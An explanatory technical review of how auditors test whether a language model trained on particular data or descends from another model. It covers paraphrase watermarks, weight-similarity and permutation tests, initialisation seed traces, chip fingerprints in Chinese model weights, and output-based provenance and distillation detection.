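The strongest results at a low dose come from Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*. They have a language model rephrase every item in a dataset several times, each time with a different watermark key. They publish one version, chosen at random, and keep the others private. An auditor then checks whether a model predicts the published version better than the private ones.

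The team continued training Pythia 1B on 6.7 billion tokens that included rephrased questions from four well-known AI tests. Each question appeared once, and each set of questions made up less than 0.001% of the text.

| Test set | p-value with watermarked paraphrases | p-value with plain paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.00012 | 0.02 |
| ARC-C | 0.00028 | 0.005 |
| MMLU | 0.0007 | 0.02 |
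| GSM8K | 0.0000066 | 0.0014 |

About 600 questions were enough for a p-value near 0.001, and keeping more than five private versions brought little benefit.

Rastogi and colleagues calculate these p-values with a paired t-test rather than the rank test, which could never give less than 1/6 with one published and five private versions of a whole dataset. The t-test treats every question as separate evidence and assumes that models have no general preference for the wording that one key produces. The researchers checked this assumption by applying the published keys to other questions that the model had not trained on, and found no significant preference. An owner who wants the guarantee of the rank test can make a separate random choice for each document. The auditor then compares the average score of the published choices with those of 999 other random sets of choices.

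Rephrasing text to watermark it can leave its writers wanting changes. When authors reviewed 40 watermarked versions of their own abstracts, they preferred 4 and accepted 24, but wanted minor edits to 11 and major edits to 1. Rephrasing test questions had little effect on scores, with Gemma-2 2B scoring 51.9 on the rephrased TriviaQA and 52.7 on the original. An older way of marking text, which swaps letters for near-identical characters from other alphabets, cut the same model's score to 23.6. The experiments covered only continued training of one small model, so they do not show how well such faint marks survive a full training run.

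### Surviving deduplication and filters

Removing duplicates before training is a problem for markers that rely on repetition. Cui and colleagues tested three kinds of marker against standard deduplication and against a filter they designed to find markers. The table combines their results with the doses reported above.

| Marker | Dose that gave a signal | Standard deduplication | Filter aimed at markers |
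|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | About 90 occurrences, sometimes 12 | Short strings survived | Detected |
| Repeated natural-looking passage | 1,000 copies in one book | Removed about half the copies | Detected |
| Invented fact in varied wording | 256 documents in 100 million tokens | Survived | Survived |
| Choice between paraphrases | One copy each of about 600 questions | Not tested, but nothing repeats | Not tested |
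| Statistical watermark | 5% of the training text | Not tested | Not tested |

The doses are not directly comparable because the models and the amounts of training text differ so much. The random strings in the filtering test were also only ten characters long. Longer strings are easier to detect in a model, but deduplication is also more likely to catch them. Varying the copies slightly can help them survive deduplication. In *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), changing 4 tokens in each 100-token copy made removal very unlikely and lowered the AUC only from 0.90 to 0.87.

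A marker that survives one experimental filter may not survive a determined developer's attempts to remove it. If a filter removes the marker but leaves the article, the test will miss the developer's use of the article. Owners can reduce this risk by using two unrelated kinds of marker.

### SIGIL's simulated results

*SIGIL* (Weinberg, 2026) proposes five kinds of marker: rare words, novel phrases, unusual word order, distinctive claims and identifiers in code comments. Weinberg tested them in 36,000 simulated trials, without training a language model. A program drew scores from bell curves, with the gap between trained and untrained models set in advance from earlier literature. The paper reports an overall AUC of 0.892, and 0.864 even after complete paraphrasing. The resistance to paraphrasing therefore follows from the simulator's settings, and nobody has yet measured it.

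The paper also claims a likelihood ratio of 73 to 1 in favour of training, based on a detection rate of 73.4% at a false positive rate of 1%. But the average score in that condition is 2.35, barely above the cut-off of 2.326, so only about half of the trained models should score above the cut-off, which gives a ratio of about 51 to 1.

SIGIL compares markers with "matched controls" rather than with unseen markers from the same draw. Its simulator is designed so that untrained models score both equally. With a real model, the false positive rate would depend on how closely the controls matched the markers.

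### Committing to the draw before release

In any list of 1,000 strings, one ranks first. An owner who could decide after seeing the scores which string to call "the marker" could claim p = 0.001 against every model in the world. The owner therefore has to fix the choice in advance and be able to prove it later:

1. Generate the candidate markers. Write down which documents will carry the chosen one, how the auditor will score it and what p-value will count as a match.
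2. Publish a dated hash of this record. Include a long secret random number in the record so that nobody can work out its contents by guessing.
3. Select the marker with a public random number announced afterwards, such as a lottery result, using a rule fixed in the record.
4. Release the data with that marker and keep the other candidates secret.
5. At the audit, hand over the record. The auditor recomputes the hash and repeats the selection.

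The third step is necessary because a hash proves when the owner fixed the marker, but not that it was chosen at random. Without this step, an owner could choose the sentence to which existing models already assign the highest probability, and later models would probably rank it highly too. In SIGIL, the owner deposits the details in sealed escrow, which can replace the hash if both sides trust the escrow holder.

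Testing a model through its developer's service reveals the unseen markers to the developer, who may train later models on them. That training would hide real use of the data, not create false matches. The owner should still use fresh markers for each test or have the auditor run the weights privately.

### Why published data is usually too late to mark

Text that is already public was not drawn at random from a set of versions, so there are no alternatives that the owner was equally likely to publish. Writing alternatives afterwards does not help, because they may differ detectably from the original. Rastogi and colleagues found that a simple word-counting classifier could tell human-written test questions from machine paraphrases on four of five datasets, with an AUC above 0.8, but could not tell apart two paraphrases made with different keys. A model might assign a higher probability to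 the original because of the same differences the classifier detected, without having trained on it. Adding a marker to a website today can help prove only the use of copies collected later, since copies that developers already hold don't contain it.

Some published data already contains suitable random strings. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, use hashes, shortened web links and cryptocurrency addresses. Because the procedures that generate these strings are known, an auditor can produce as many equally likely alternatives as needed and rank the real string among them. On Pythia and OLMo models with known training data, the method identified the training datasets with no false positives. It suits code and technical forums much better than novels, which rarely contain hashes. The auditor also has to check where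 else the string appears, since some hashes occur in error messages across the web.

### What a positive result leaves open

A low p-value is strong evidence that the published marker influenced the model, but it does not show how the marker reached the training data. The developer may have scraped the owner's site, downloaded a public dataset that included the marker, bought the articles from a licensed reseller, or trained on another model's output that repeated the marker.

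The owner can narrow down how the data reached a developer by using a separate marker for each channel, for example one for the public website and one for each licensee. A match with only the website's marker would undermine a developer's claim that it got the articles solely from a news agency, although the developer may have got them from someone else who copied the website. The auditor needs the developer's records of where it obtained the data to determine whether this happened.

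## Comparing weights to test whether one model descends from another

A derived model starts as an exact copy of its parent's weights, and later training usually changes them only slightly. An auditor who has both models' weights can compare them directly for this resemblance. Two models trained separately start from different random weights, so most of their individual weights are unrelated, even if the developers used the same data.

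The difficulty is deciding how much resemblance is too much, because separately trained models also look alike in some respects.

### Four ways to measure resemblance

The most direct measure is cosine similarity. It treats two lists of weights, a and b, as arrows and measures how closely their directions agree:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Identical lists score 1. Two unrelated random lists of length d score close to 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. For lists of 4,096 weights, the standard deviation is about 0.016, so a score of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations above chance.

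An auditor has to compare the weights of corresponding hidden units in the two models. Each layer contains thousands of these units, each of which computes one number, and their order in the file is arbitrary. If a developer removes some units to make a smaller model, the 500th unit in the new file may correspond to the 870th in the old one.

Per-layer spread avoids this problem. The auditor takes the attention weights, which control how much each token draws on earlier ones, and calculates their standard deviation in each layer ℓ:

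s(ℓ) = √(mean of (w − w̄)² over the attention weights in layer ℓ)

The values for all the layers form a profile, and the auditor calculates the correlation between the two models' profiles. The order of the units does not affect the result. The drawback is that the method reduces a model with 48 layers and billions of weights to 48 numbers for each type of attention weight.

Singular values keep more detail. A matrix of weights W stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions, and the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are those amounts. Reordering the rows or columns does not change them, and adding a change E to the matrix moves each one by a limited amount:

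|σᵢ(W + E) − σᵢ(W)| ≤ σ₁(E)

Comparing singular values can make separately trained models look related wherever training has changed the random starting weights little, because two random matrices of the same shape and scale have almost the same singular values.

For the fourth measure, the auditor runs the same text through both models and records the output, or activation, of every hidden unit at every token. The auditor then pairs the units whose activations are most similar, regardless of their positions in the two files. This takes more computing than the other three measures.

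| Measure | Fine-tuning | Pruning | Merging | Quantisation (storing weights less precisely) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Survives: 0.995 if the change is a tenth the size of the weights | Survives if the developer only sets small weights to zero (about 0.96 for the smallest half); otherwise needs matching first | Falls with the parent's share: about 0.71 for an equal mix of two unrelated models | Survives: about 0.99 with 16 levels |
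| Per-layer spread | Usually survives | Survives unless layers are missing | Blends the parents' profiles | Survives |
| Singular values | Survive light training | Shift when units are missing | Change a lot if the parents are unrelated | Survive |
| Matched activations | Survive | Survive, and can show which units remain | Survive best if the parents share an ancestor | Should survive, since outputs barely change |

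The cosine figures are calculations that assume the weights follow a bell curve and change in random directions. In practice, developers mostly merge fine-tuned versions of one base model. The merged model resembles the base and all its other descendants, so an auditor can easily identify the family but may struggle to tell which members were merged.

*SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several measures on LeafBench, a collection of 58 public models with known ancestry. A version of cosine similarity and the per-layer spread both separated derived from unrelated models almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.994 and 0.995. A measure that compares activations without pairing individual units had an AUC of 0.914, and only about 0.87 on fine-tuned or quantised models.

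### Why a fixed cut-off misleads

Many of these tests report a match when the score is above a fixed cut-off, often 0.8. Tong and colleagues showed that this can fail by training small models whose ancestry they controlled. When they further trained a base model for web text on computer code, the cosine similarity between the two models across all weights was 0.585, so a test with a cut-off of 0.8 would miss the relationship.

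But an unrelated model with the same further training scored only 0.301, so a cut-off based on unrelated models would probably have detected the descendant. The unrelated model's score was above zero most likely because some weights start at the same constant in every model.

The per-layer spread produced the opposite error. An unrelated model that the team had trained further on children's stories scored 0.950, well above the cut-off. These models had 12 layers, so each profile had few points and a high correlation could arise more easily than in a large model. Even so, the auditor needs to know what unrelated models score under similar conditions, and the best source of that information is the model itself.

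### Exact p-values from shuffled copies

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests the null hypothesis that two models started from independent random weights. It uses the arbitrary order of hidden units to calculate exactly how much similarity to expect by chance under that hypothesis.

A model's random starting weights are equally likely under any ordering of its units, and ordinary training updates every unit by the same rule. The same training was therefore equally likely to produce the finished model with its units in any other order. An auditor can shuffle the units of model A to make many copies in seconds, without training anything, and measure how similar each copy is to model B. If A and B are unrelated, the original A is no more likely than any of the copies to be the most similar to B. The auditor can therefore apply the same rank test as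 for canaries, with shuffled copies in place of the unseen markers.

Ranking also improves measures that are unreliable on their own. Earlier work had found that the plain distance between two models' weights was one such measure, but when Zhu and colleagues ranked it against the distances for shuffled copies, it identified every related pair in their experiments.

With 99 copies, p cannot go below 0.01. To get smaller values without millions of copies, the team pairs each unit i in A with its most similar partner π(i) in B, under the rule that no unit has two partners. In related models, unit 1 tends to pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. In unrelated models the pairing is random. For h units, the auditor calculates

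r = 1 − 6 × Σ(π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1))

A perfect pairing gives r = 1. With 10,000 units, r varies around 0 by chance with a standard deviation of 0.01, so r = 0.05 has a p-value of about 3 in 10 million.

Each layer gives a separate p-value. The auditor combines the p-values from all L layers by calculating −2 × Σ ln p(ℓ), which follows a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom if the models are unrelated. If each of 32 layers gave a p-value of 0.1, which is weak evidence on its own, the combined p-value would be about 2 in 100 million.

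Zhu and colleagues tested 21 public models that share the design of Meta's Llama-7B. The models fall into six families, and 69 of the 210 possible pairs are related. All 69 gave negligible p-values, while unrelated pairs gave values such as 0.25 or 0.60. One of the related models, Llemma, was trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of what Meta had used for the original. The tests also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, to Llama 2-70B.

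To check for false positives, the team trained two models on the same data but with different starting weights and data order. They found no relationship between the two models' weights or activations at any of four stages, as the theory predicts.

The test's guarantee depends on the training of only one of the two models, so a company that suspects copying can rely on what it knows about its own training without trusting the other side. The other side can still make the test less sensitive, because some changes to a copied weights file hide the match without changing the model's behaviour.

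### Testing altered or pruned models

Zhu and colleagues' second test is meant for such cases, and for models of different designs. In many language models, each hidden unit multiplies two signals, known as gate and up. The auditor pairs the units of one model with those of the other, once by their gate signals and again by their up signals. The two pairings should link the same units if one model descends from the other, even if the units' order has changed completely, but should agree only by chance if the models are unrelated.

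This gives up the exact p-value, because nobody has proved that the result is uniformly distributed for unrelated models. In practice, it was close to uniform across the 141 unrelated pairs and vanishingly small for all 69 related pairs. But 141 pairs can only show that the values are roughly calibrated down to about 1%. An auditor should therefore read the values reported for some related pairs, such as 10⁻⁶¹, as very strong evidence and not as literal odds.

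The test can also compare single layers, which shows where copied material ended up. Meta said it made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B. Zhu and colleagues identified which of the larger model's 32 blocks had supplied the smaller model's 28. They also found that the hidden units Meta kept, 8,192 out of 14,336 in each block, came from all over the original. When the team replaced individual layers of a fine-tuned model with newly trained ones, the test still found the relationship.

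Comparing weights can't distinguish a parent from a sibling, because two models fine-tuned from a common ancestor look related in the same way as a parent and its descendant. A test that withstands the alterations researchers have tried may still fail on others, since no one can list every possible alteration. An auditor can reduce this risk by combining measures with different weaknesses, as Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA does, and by keeping the input text private.

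A match also isn't evidence of wrongdoing. Cisco's *models dont have passports* (2026) notes that Nvidia's own documentation names Alibaba's Qwen as the source of the base weights for some Nemotron models.

### Why weights do not reveal distillation

Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of its teacher, and their first test cannot detect a link between the two. Shuffling the teacher's hidden units does not change its outputs, so a student that learns only from those outputs ends up with the same weights whichever shuffled version supplied them. The student's weights therefore contain no information about the order of the teacher's units, which the test relies on.

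These tests detect distillation only when the student started from its teacher's weights. Zhu and colleagues' second test links distilgpt2 to GPT-2 with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶³, and they list the pair as related, which they define as sharing starting weights. Tong and colleagues report near-perfect detection of "distillation", but in LeafBench a model qualifies as derived only if its developer used the source's weights. A student trained from fresh random weights would appear unrelated to its teacher, so an auditor would have to look for evidence of the teacher in the student's outputs.

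### The Pangu dispute

An anonymous group accused Huawei of deriving Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, based on the spread of the weights in each layer. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network, and the group claimed that Huawei had expanded the smaller Qwen model into this form. It reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' per-layer spreads, compared with 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated pairs.

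Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied building the model by further training another company's model. It said it had followed the licence terms for the open-source code it used.

The gap between 0.7 and 0.927 is large enough to need an explanation, and the same kind of measure did very well on the public models in LeafBench. But the background range is reliable only if it comes from enough suitable pairs. If the group had measured 20 unrelated pairs (an invented figure) and all had scored lower, the rank test would give a p-value of 1/21, or about 5%. Those pairs would also need to resemble Pangu and Qwen in depth, design and training data, since any of these can affect the profile. Tong and colleagues' unrelated small model, which scored 0.950, shared its design and its first training data with the model they compared it to.

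Neither side's account settled the matter, because the published correlation could not distinguish copied weights from a similar training recipe, and a denial is not evidence. Zhu and colleagues' second test would examine the claim better because it can compare individual components across different designs and doesn't treat similar training as descent. Early checkpoints from Huawei would be better still, if an auditor could confirm they were genuine.

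### Traces of the random starting values

Tong and colleagues look for a mark that exists before training begins. Developers generate a model's starting weights with a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a number called the seed into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed and settings always give the same sequence.

An untrained model has learned nothing, so one might expect it to favour no token over another. In fact it strongly prefers some, and which ones depends on the seed. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) attributes these preferences to the structure of the network itself. Training overrides most of them but leaves a faint remainder, which Tong and colleagues measure as follows:

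1. Feed thousands of random inputs to both models, so that neither can rely on remembered text.
2. Find the outputs to which each model gives the lowest average scores, and keep those on both lists.
3. For each of these outputs, rank the inputs by how strongly each model favours it, and calculate the correlation between the two models' rankings.
4. Check whether the correlations are higher than those from pure noise.

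The average correlation between a trained model and its own starting point was about 0.006. With one output and 10,000 inputs, chance alone produces differences of that size, so the evidence comes from averaging over many outputs.

In the small models, the test linked each trained model to its own starting weights after training on about 10 billion tokens, with p-values from 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.007. The older measures all failed to do this. Models trained on the same data in the same order, differing only in their seed, gave p-values of 0.035 or more, above the test's cut-off of 0.01.

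The signal weakens with further training. Among public descendants of Llama 2-7B, a model fine-tuned on 370 million tokens gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁹⁶, while CodeLlama, after 500 billion tokens, gave 0.002. That is still below the cut-off but would not stand out in a screen of hundreds of models. The p-values are also less reliable than Zhu and colleagues' exact ones, because the test compares the models with random noise rather than with other trained models, which might share some preferences for reasons other than descent.

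The method could help a developer that truthfully says it trained its model from scratch. The developer can disclose its seed and settings, and an auditor can regenerate the starting weights and test whether the finished model still shows traces of them. A positive result would support the claim, but it would not rule out a later merge with someone else's weights.

### How a processor leaves a pattern in the weights

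In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, used models' starting values to investigate which chips had generated those values. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reports that six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group match Nvidia's Blackwell chips, whose export to China the United States restricts. Earlier models from the same companies match Nvidia's older Hopper generation.

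Some starting values survive training unchanged. A model has a row of weights for every token in its vocabulary, including reserved tokens that never occur in the training text. Training may not adjust those rows, so the published file can still contain their original random numbers.

PyTorch, the software DePue examined, divides the job of generating these numbers among many parallel workers, called threads. Kasanmascheff, in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, gives DePue's simplified example. With 48 workers, the first one fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 workers, the same numbers go to positions 1, 41 and 81. In general, the k-th number from worker j goes to

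position = j + (k − 1) × W

where W is the number of workers. The first 40 positions are the same in both cases, and every later position gets a different number.

On a real chip, W depends on the number of processing units, known as streaming multiprocessors. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using* gives 2,048 threads per unit for large sets of weights. This leads to the following totals:

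| Chip | Processing units | Workers (W) |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 132 | 270,336 |
| Blackwell B200 or B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| Blackwell GB200 or GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

Chips with the same number of units leave the same pattern, so the method can't tell a B200 from a B300.

### The evidence for Blackwell chips

DePue did not know the seeds, so he searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for one that reproduced the surviving values. A search that large will produce some close matches by luck. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of six trillion random tries should be a little over 7 standard deviations above average. DePue used his own model to estimate this figure at about 8. According to Kasanmascheff, the best results for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385, and DePue then tested the settings on weights he had left out of the search.

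He also ran the generator on real chips. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Blackwell B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows bit for bit. Another 16 rows were highly correlated with the reproduction, and training had partly changed the remaining 8, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). For the older DeepSeek-V3, a Hopper H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values. Neither chip reproduced the other model's values, and changing the seed by one eliminated the match. A rented GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows that DePue tested from Moonshot's Kimi K3.

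DePue found the same seed in both DeepSeek models, so a difference in seed cannot explain why each matched only one chip. But if two developers happened to use the same seed, software, chip and model design, their models would start from identical weights. A test of descent could then report a relationship even though neither developer had copied the other.

DePue also applied the method to 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and the results matched the disclosures every time. If the 24 cases are independent, this suggests an error rate below about 12% with 95% confidence. This check relies on developers' own statements, and few are available. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on the site in May 2026 and found that most developers give little information about training hardware. The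 tests on physical chips are stronger evidence because they don't rely on disclosure.

### The AMD alternative

DePue showed that a rival chip, AMD's MI300X, can produce the same layouts as Blackwell chips when only 148 or 152 of its 304 processing units are active.

He could rule out AMD chips for only one of the six models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Nvidia and AMD chips round some calculations differently, and 377 of the surviving values in that model depend on which maker's chip was used. Of these, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. For the other five models, he can argue only that a developer would have had to configure its AMD chips consistently in an odd way for no obvious reason. That seems unlikely, but it is a judgement about motives, not a measurement. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) adds that the AMD hardware is also restricted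 from export to China, so the policy question would remain even if AMD chips were used.

### What outsiders have checked

Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that, according to DePue, senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic independently checked the findings. DePue did not name the researchers, and both companies compete with the four Chinese developers, so their review is a poor substitute for one by a neutral laboratory.

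Soha also cites a 14 November analysis by New Runtime, which found data for only five sets of weights in the public code repository. Data for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1-Pro was missing, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. Kasanmascheff says reviewers can get the scripts and test data on request. Unlike the evidence in the Pangu dispute, the central experiment should be fairly easy to repeat for anyone with the scripts, the public weights and a rented B300.

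### Initialisation, training and location

The pattern identifies the chip that generated the starting values. A developer could generate them on one machine and train on thousands of others, and Unemployment Labs says the pattern supports the inference that Blackwell chips were used for training "without proving" it. DePue estimates that V4-Flash needed 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwell chips for six to eight weeks, with a wider range of 250 to 4,500 chips. His estimate assumes that the model was trained on the same type of chip that generated the starting values.

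Later models can also inherit the pattern. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1-Pro by further training K3, so the six matches represent at most five separate starts. Another Moonshot model, Kimi K2.7-Code, has Hopper-era weights with a small part that matches a B200 or B300, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*. An auditor should therefore treat a match as evidence only about the rows that contain the pattern. DePue found no pattern in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so the test does not show which chips DeepSeek used.

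The weights don't show where a chip was, who owned it or how the developer accessed it. Fernholz, in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*, writes that the chips could have been in an offshore data centre, a common arrangement for Chinese companies. As far as Tom's Hardware could tell, it was not illegal for them to rent Blackwell chips abroad. Kasanmascheff notes that American licensing rules can also cover chips exported to companies outside China whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. To decide whether anyone broke those rules, investigators would need shipping records, rental contracts and details of who owned the data centre.

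## Testing descent and distillation from outputs alone

Most commercial developers keep their weights private, so an auditor usually has to look for signs of descent in a model's outputs. Outputs may be enough to show that two models behave alike, but not why, because models also become alike when developers train them on the same data or train one on the other's answers.

### Counting matching tokens

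Fine-tuning usually changes a model's behaviour only a little, so a derived model should often continue a sentence the way its parent would. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, built a test on this. The auditor draws short random prompts, avoiding any that nearly every model would continue in the same way, and records each model's most probable next token. The similarity of two models is

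μ = prompts on which both choose the same token / all prompts

No fixed value of μ indicates descent, so the auditor also measures how often the suspected model agrees with control models that are known not to be its ancestors. A standard test for comparing two rates then gives

z = (μ − μ(c)) / √(2 × m × (1 − m) / T)

where μ(c) is the agreement with a control, m is the average of the two rates and T is the number of prompts. Suppose the suspected model agrees with its alleged parent on 62% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 58% (invented figures). Then z is 3.2, and the p-value is about 0.0008. With only 300 prompts, z would be 1 and the gap could easily be chance. The auditor reports descent only if the alleged parent beats every control, with stricter cut-offs to allow for the number of comparisons.

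Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the matches the test reported were correct (its precision), and it found 80–90% of the derived models (its sensitivity). It had similar accuracy with only 500 prompts when they were the ones on which the known models disagreed most. The true parent was the most similar model in only 93% of cases in one collection and 89% in the other, so the sensitivity was close to the maximum for this approach.

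The largest model had 4 billion weights, far fewer than a leading commercial model. The test can also name only parents on the auditor's list. If the real parent is missing, it may find nothing or pick one of the parent's relatives. In the larger collection, 383 of 531 models were derived from others, so precision would probably be lower in a market where copying is rare. Precision rose to nearly 100% when the auditor named a single suspect in advance, because the only possible false match was then to that model.

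With more prompts, the test found more derived models, but its precision fell. The p-value accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts, so with enough prompts the test will detect any real difference in similarity, including one unrelated to descent.

### Similar models with no common ancestor

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a false match. Two Pythia models with 1.4 billion weights each were trained separately, one on the Pile and the other on a version of it without duplicates. They agreed on 79.8% of prompts, while one of them agreed with its fine-tuned descendant on only 77.1%. Nikolić and colleagues' test gave the unrelated pair a p-value of about 1 in 100,000.

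Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, measured how common this problem is. They gave 250 fixed prompts about facts, code and mathematics to 32 open models and listed each model's 20 most probable next tokens. For two lists A and B, the score is

overlap = tokens in both lists / tokens in either list

Two lists of 20 tokens that share ten score 10/30, or 0.33. Some tokens are common whatever the prompt, so the team calculated the overlap between answers to different prompts and subtracted it.

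| Relationship | Pairs | Average overlap | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training on identical data | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Larger and smaller models of one family | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Older and newer models from one developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No known link | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Models that shared only their training data were at least as similar as a parent and its descendant. The top two rows contain just three pairs each, but comparisons with other models trained on the Pile, including some from a different organisation, also gave high scores.

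These scores come from a layer near the end of each model, which an auditor can read only with the weights. A version that uses the five most probable output tokens worked nearly as well, distinguishing same-family pairs from other pairs with an AUC of 0.87.

The team then tried to find the parents of five models that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on answers from its R1 model. Among 33 candidates, the true parent ranked first for one model and second for the other four. For one model, the top candidate had a different parent but had also been trained on R1's answers, which perhaps explains the match. When the researchers removed the true parent from the list, a relative from the same developer ranked first in all five cases.

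Wu and colleagues don't claim to identify exact descent, because the score ranges for different relationships overlap and a single score can't show which relationship holds. They suggest using the method to narrow the search to a few candidates for closer testing. It can help with this, since the one parent it ranked first was a specialised mathematics model that a guess based on size and vocabulary would have missed.

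### Looking for the order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid the problem of shared data by testing for the random order in which the developer used the data, which separate training runs don't normally share. Models tend to retain recent training text better than older text, so a model descended from another should still predict text from late in its parent's training slightly better than text from earlier on.

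The test needs the parent's training data in its original order, and works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of passages and note when the parent's developer used each one.
2. Measure the probability that the suspected model assigns to each passage.
3. Divide by the probability from an unrelated reference model, because some passages are easy for any model to predict.
4. Calculate the rank correlation ρ between these adjusted probabilities and the passages' positions in training.

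If the developer shuffled the data at random and the suspected model is independent of that training run, every order was equally likely, so any correlation is due to chance. An auditor can get an exact p-value by comparing the correlation for the real order with those for shuffled orders, much as the weight tests use shuffled copies. For large samples, z is roughly ρ × √n, where ρ is the correlation and n is the number of passages. The correlations are typically only 0.001 to 0.1, but a correlation of 0.01 gives z = 3.2 with 100,000 passages and z = 10 with a million.

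The team tested 41 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion weights. All but six had p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or less, while models unrelated to Pythia all had p-values above 0.1. The results also suggest an error in the public record. The documentation for a widely used Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights says its training data had no duplicates, but the model matched the data order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

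The false positive rate holds even if the training order is public. A match shows a link to that order, which could come from copied weights or from a new run that reused the order. For example, Pythia's developer trained models of several sizes from separate starting weights in the same order, and the test matched each of them to it. Keeping the order private makes it less likely that a match comes from a new run.

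Few developers will want to publish their training data in order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only one part, such as the Wikipedia pages. A developer can also run the test privately, but outsiders would then have to trust the result. The test checks one known parent at a time, so it cannot confirm that a model has no parent.

### Costs, with and without queries

The test takes the least work when the auditor can get probabilities from the suspected model. If the service returns only text, the auditor can estimate the probabilities by asking for the next token and checking whether it matches the training passage. For one OLMo model, a single reply to each of 3 million prompts gave a p-value of 0.00016.

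Sometimes the auditor has only text that someone else generated, such as the posts of a suspected bot. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two approaches. One counts the phrases that the text shares with each part of the training data, since models sometimes repeat what they learned recently. The other repeats the last part of the parent model's training several times with the data in new orders, then checks whether the original model predicts the text better than the retrained copies do.

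| Method | Needed from the suspected model | Main cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying training passages | Probabilities for 64 million tokens | About $179 at May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini | Usually p < 0.001 |
| Matching phrases | 1.28 million tokens of text | A searchable index of the training data | Median p = 0.025 |
| Retraining on new orders | 320 tokens of text | Repeating the last 2% of training several times | p < 0.001 |

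The retraining result comes from toy models with 3 million weights and uses approximate p-values. With a 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave 0.06 or more. That test had only two retrained copies for comparison.

Further training weakens both text-only methods. In the toy models, the retraining method stopped working once the fine-tuning data reached 1% of the size of the original training data. Phrase matching gave no clear signal after 43% more training, even with 19 million tokens of text. An auditor who can query the model directly should do so.

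### Why the student alone does not reveal its teacher

A student model trained to imitate its teacher may agree with it on many prompts, so a high agreement rate doesn't show whether the developer copied the teacher's weights or trained on its answers. An auditor could test for distillation by collecting answers from several possible teachers and checking which teacher's answers the student predicts best.

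Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, show that a student's loss rarely identifies its teacher. They trained students on about 1,000 answers from one of three teachers and kept the 19 students that improved. For each, they picked from four candidate teachers the one whose text gave the student the lowest loss. This was right for only two of the 19, which is worse than guessing. Some models' text is easy for any model to predict, so it tends to get the lowest loss whoever the teacher was.

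The method becomes far more accurate with a reference model, ideally an earlier version of the student from before the suspected distillation. For each candidate teacher, the auditor calculates

gain = reference's loss − student's loss

on that teacher's answers. Suppose the student has a loss of 0.90 on teacher A's answers and 0.60 on teacher B's, while the reference has 1.00 and 0.62 (invented figures). The student predicts B's answers better, but training improved its predictions of A's by 0.10 and of B's by only 0.02. This points to A.

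The method identified the right teacher for all 19 students when each student's original model served as the reference, even though the test questions differed from the training questions. In a separate check, 32 training examples were enough for the teacher to rank first. The method also picked R1 out of ten candidates for seven public models, six made by DeepSeek and one by another team.

Those results depend on access that an auditor may not get. The auditor has to measure the probabilities that both the student and the reference assign to text the auditor chooses, which isn't possible with a service that returns only its own replies. The reference must also be similar enough to the student. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, without the long reasoning before them, the method identified none of R1's students. Some commercial developers show users only a summary of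 a model's reasoning or none at all, so the method is least reliable for their models.

### When the true teacher may not be on the list

One candidate will always rank first, even if the student had no teacher. Rawat and colleagues therefore conclude that there was distillation only if the same candidate is clearly ahead of the runner-up on two sets of questions.

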